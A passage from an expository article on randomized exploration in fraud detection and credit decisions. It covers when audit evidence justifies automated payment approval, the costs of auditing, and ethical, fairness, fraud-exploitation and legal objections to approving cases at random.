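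Revelas and colleagues conjecture that a strategy is consistent if the investigated claims keep varying in every direction, but they have not proved it. They also compared their draw with a version of Thompson sampling that splits claims into 50 groups and learns each group's fraud rate separately. This version was slow to learn low fraud rates because it seldom picks groups that appear to have little fraud. The comparison favours their method, since the simulated fraud followed the formula that the method assumes.

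### How long the evidence lasts

Outcomes bought in October describe October's thieves. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, asks when past checks justify letting a system approve or block payments without a human. A random sample of payments goes to audit, and the results arrive after a delay. Deng proves that if fraud among the newest payments can change without limit, the records are compatible with a current error rate of 0% and of 100%, so no calculation can certify the system. The firm has to commit in advance to a limit on how fast the error rate can rise. The system may then act alone on a range of scores only if

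(upper limit on the audited error rate) + (assumed rise per day) × (average age of the audits) ≤ (error rate the firm will accept).

Old evidence therefore uses up part of the error allowance. Suppose a firm accepts a 5% error rate, wants 95% confidence, and finds no errors in its audits. It needs 59 audits if they are all fresh, but 119 if their age uses up half of the allowance.

In a public dataset of online card payments, one day's record contained 6,643 audits with 85 errors. The upper limit on the error rate was 1.906%, below the accepted 2%, so the system could approve 2,777 payments on its own. But the audits were 15 days old on average. If the firm had assumed that fraud could rise by 0.007 percentage points a day, the possible increase over 15 days would have exceeded the 0.094-point margin, and the certificate for that range of scores would have failed.

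Audits also take up analysts' time. On the same data, with labels arriving three days late, analysts handled 27.0% of all payments when 5% were audited, because the system lacked the evidence to act alone on more of them. Auditing 10% lowered that share to 23.2%, but auditing 30% raised it to 37.6%, because most of the work was then auditing.

The evidence never justified automatic *blocking* in either of the two card datasets. Deng allowed at most 5% of blocked payments to be honest, and only a set of Bitcoin transactions met that standard. But Deng simulated the audits on data that already contained the outcomes. Auditing a blocked payment in practice means approving it or contacting the customer, so the evidence would be harder to get than in the experiment.

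### Objections and replies

A firm that runs a lottery knowingly lets fraud through. In the example with 1% approval, the lottery allows 120 thefts that the rule would have stopped. Manapat points out that the merchant usually bears the loss after a dispute, so a payment processor that runs a lottery is spending its merchants' money unless it refunds them. Kilbertus and colleagues consider fully random decisions unethical in some settings, such as a court releasing defendants by coin flip.

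The usual reply is that declining also does harm, which nobody records. The 20,000 declined payments include 8,000 honest ones. This reply is good where money can make up for the damage, as when the owner of a stolen card gets a refund. It is weaker for a scam victim who loses savings, or for a borrower whose credit record, as Wei notes, is damaged by a default. A firm can leave large payments and suspected scams out of the lottery, but then it doesn't learn their outcomes.

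The lottery can also give different answers to two customers who make identical payments. The defence of a flat lottery is that both had the same chance. Bounded exploration is harder to defend, because it gives second chances only to people just below the line, who may come mostly from one group. Yang and colleagues acknowledge putting no fairness constraint on exploration. Using a fixed schedule instead, such as approving every hundredth declined case, would satisfy Kilbertus and colleagues' condition, but the decision would then depend on a customer's place in the queue, and a thief might work out the schedule.

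Thieves can exploit random approvals too. Stripe draws only once per session, so retrying within a session doesn't help, and a firm could extend this rule to the card or the device. That would still leave thieves with many cards. Manapat puts the price of a stolen card number at 5 to 20 dollars and supposes that a thief resells goods for about half their value. At 10 dollars a card, buying cards just to seek random approvals is profitable only for purchases above 2,000 dollars if the chance of approval is 1%, or above 400 dollars if it is 5%. A limit on the purchase amount removes most of the incentive, but a thief who already has a card still loses little by trying it.

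Probing also distorts the data if thieves gather where approval is most likely, because the experiment then raises the fraud rate that the firm measures.

The law limits which payments a firm can approve at random, whatever its budget. The lottery can't include a payment to someone on a sanctions list. In the European Union, a payment firm may skip strong customer authentication on a low-risk online card payment only while its fraud rate by value stays under 0.13% for payments up to 100 euros and 0.01% for payments up to 500 euros. The 120 extra frauds in the example are 0.012% of a million payments, so the lottery alone could put the firm over the limit for the larger payments. Sending the payments through a challenge would avoid this, but the firm would then learn the outcome of a challenged payment instead of one approved without a challenge.

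The law restricts lenders more directly. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive allows a loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay, and American card issuers must consider an applicant's ability to pay. Randomly approving applicants whom the lender expects to default is hard to justify under either rule. Exploration near the cut-off is easier to defend, because lenders usually set the cut-off where lending stops being profitable, and an applicant with a 25% chance of default is still likely to repay. Lenders have the least legal room to approve applicants far below the cut-off, whose outcomes are also the least observed.
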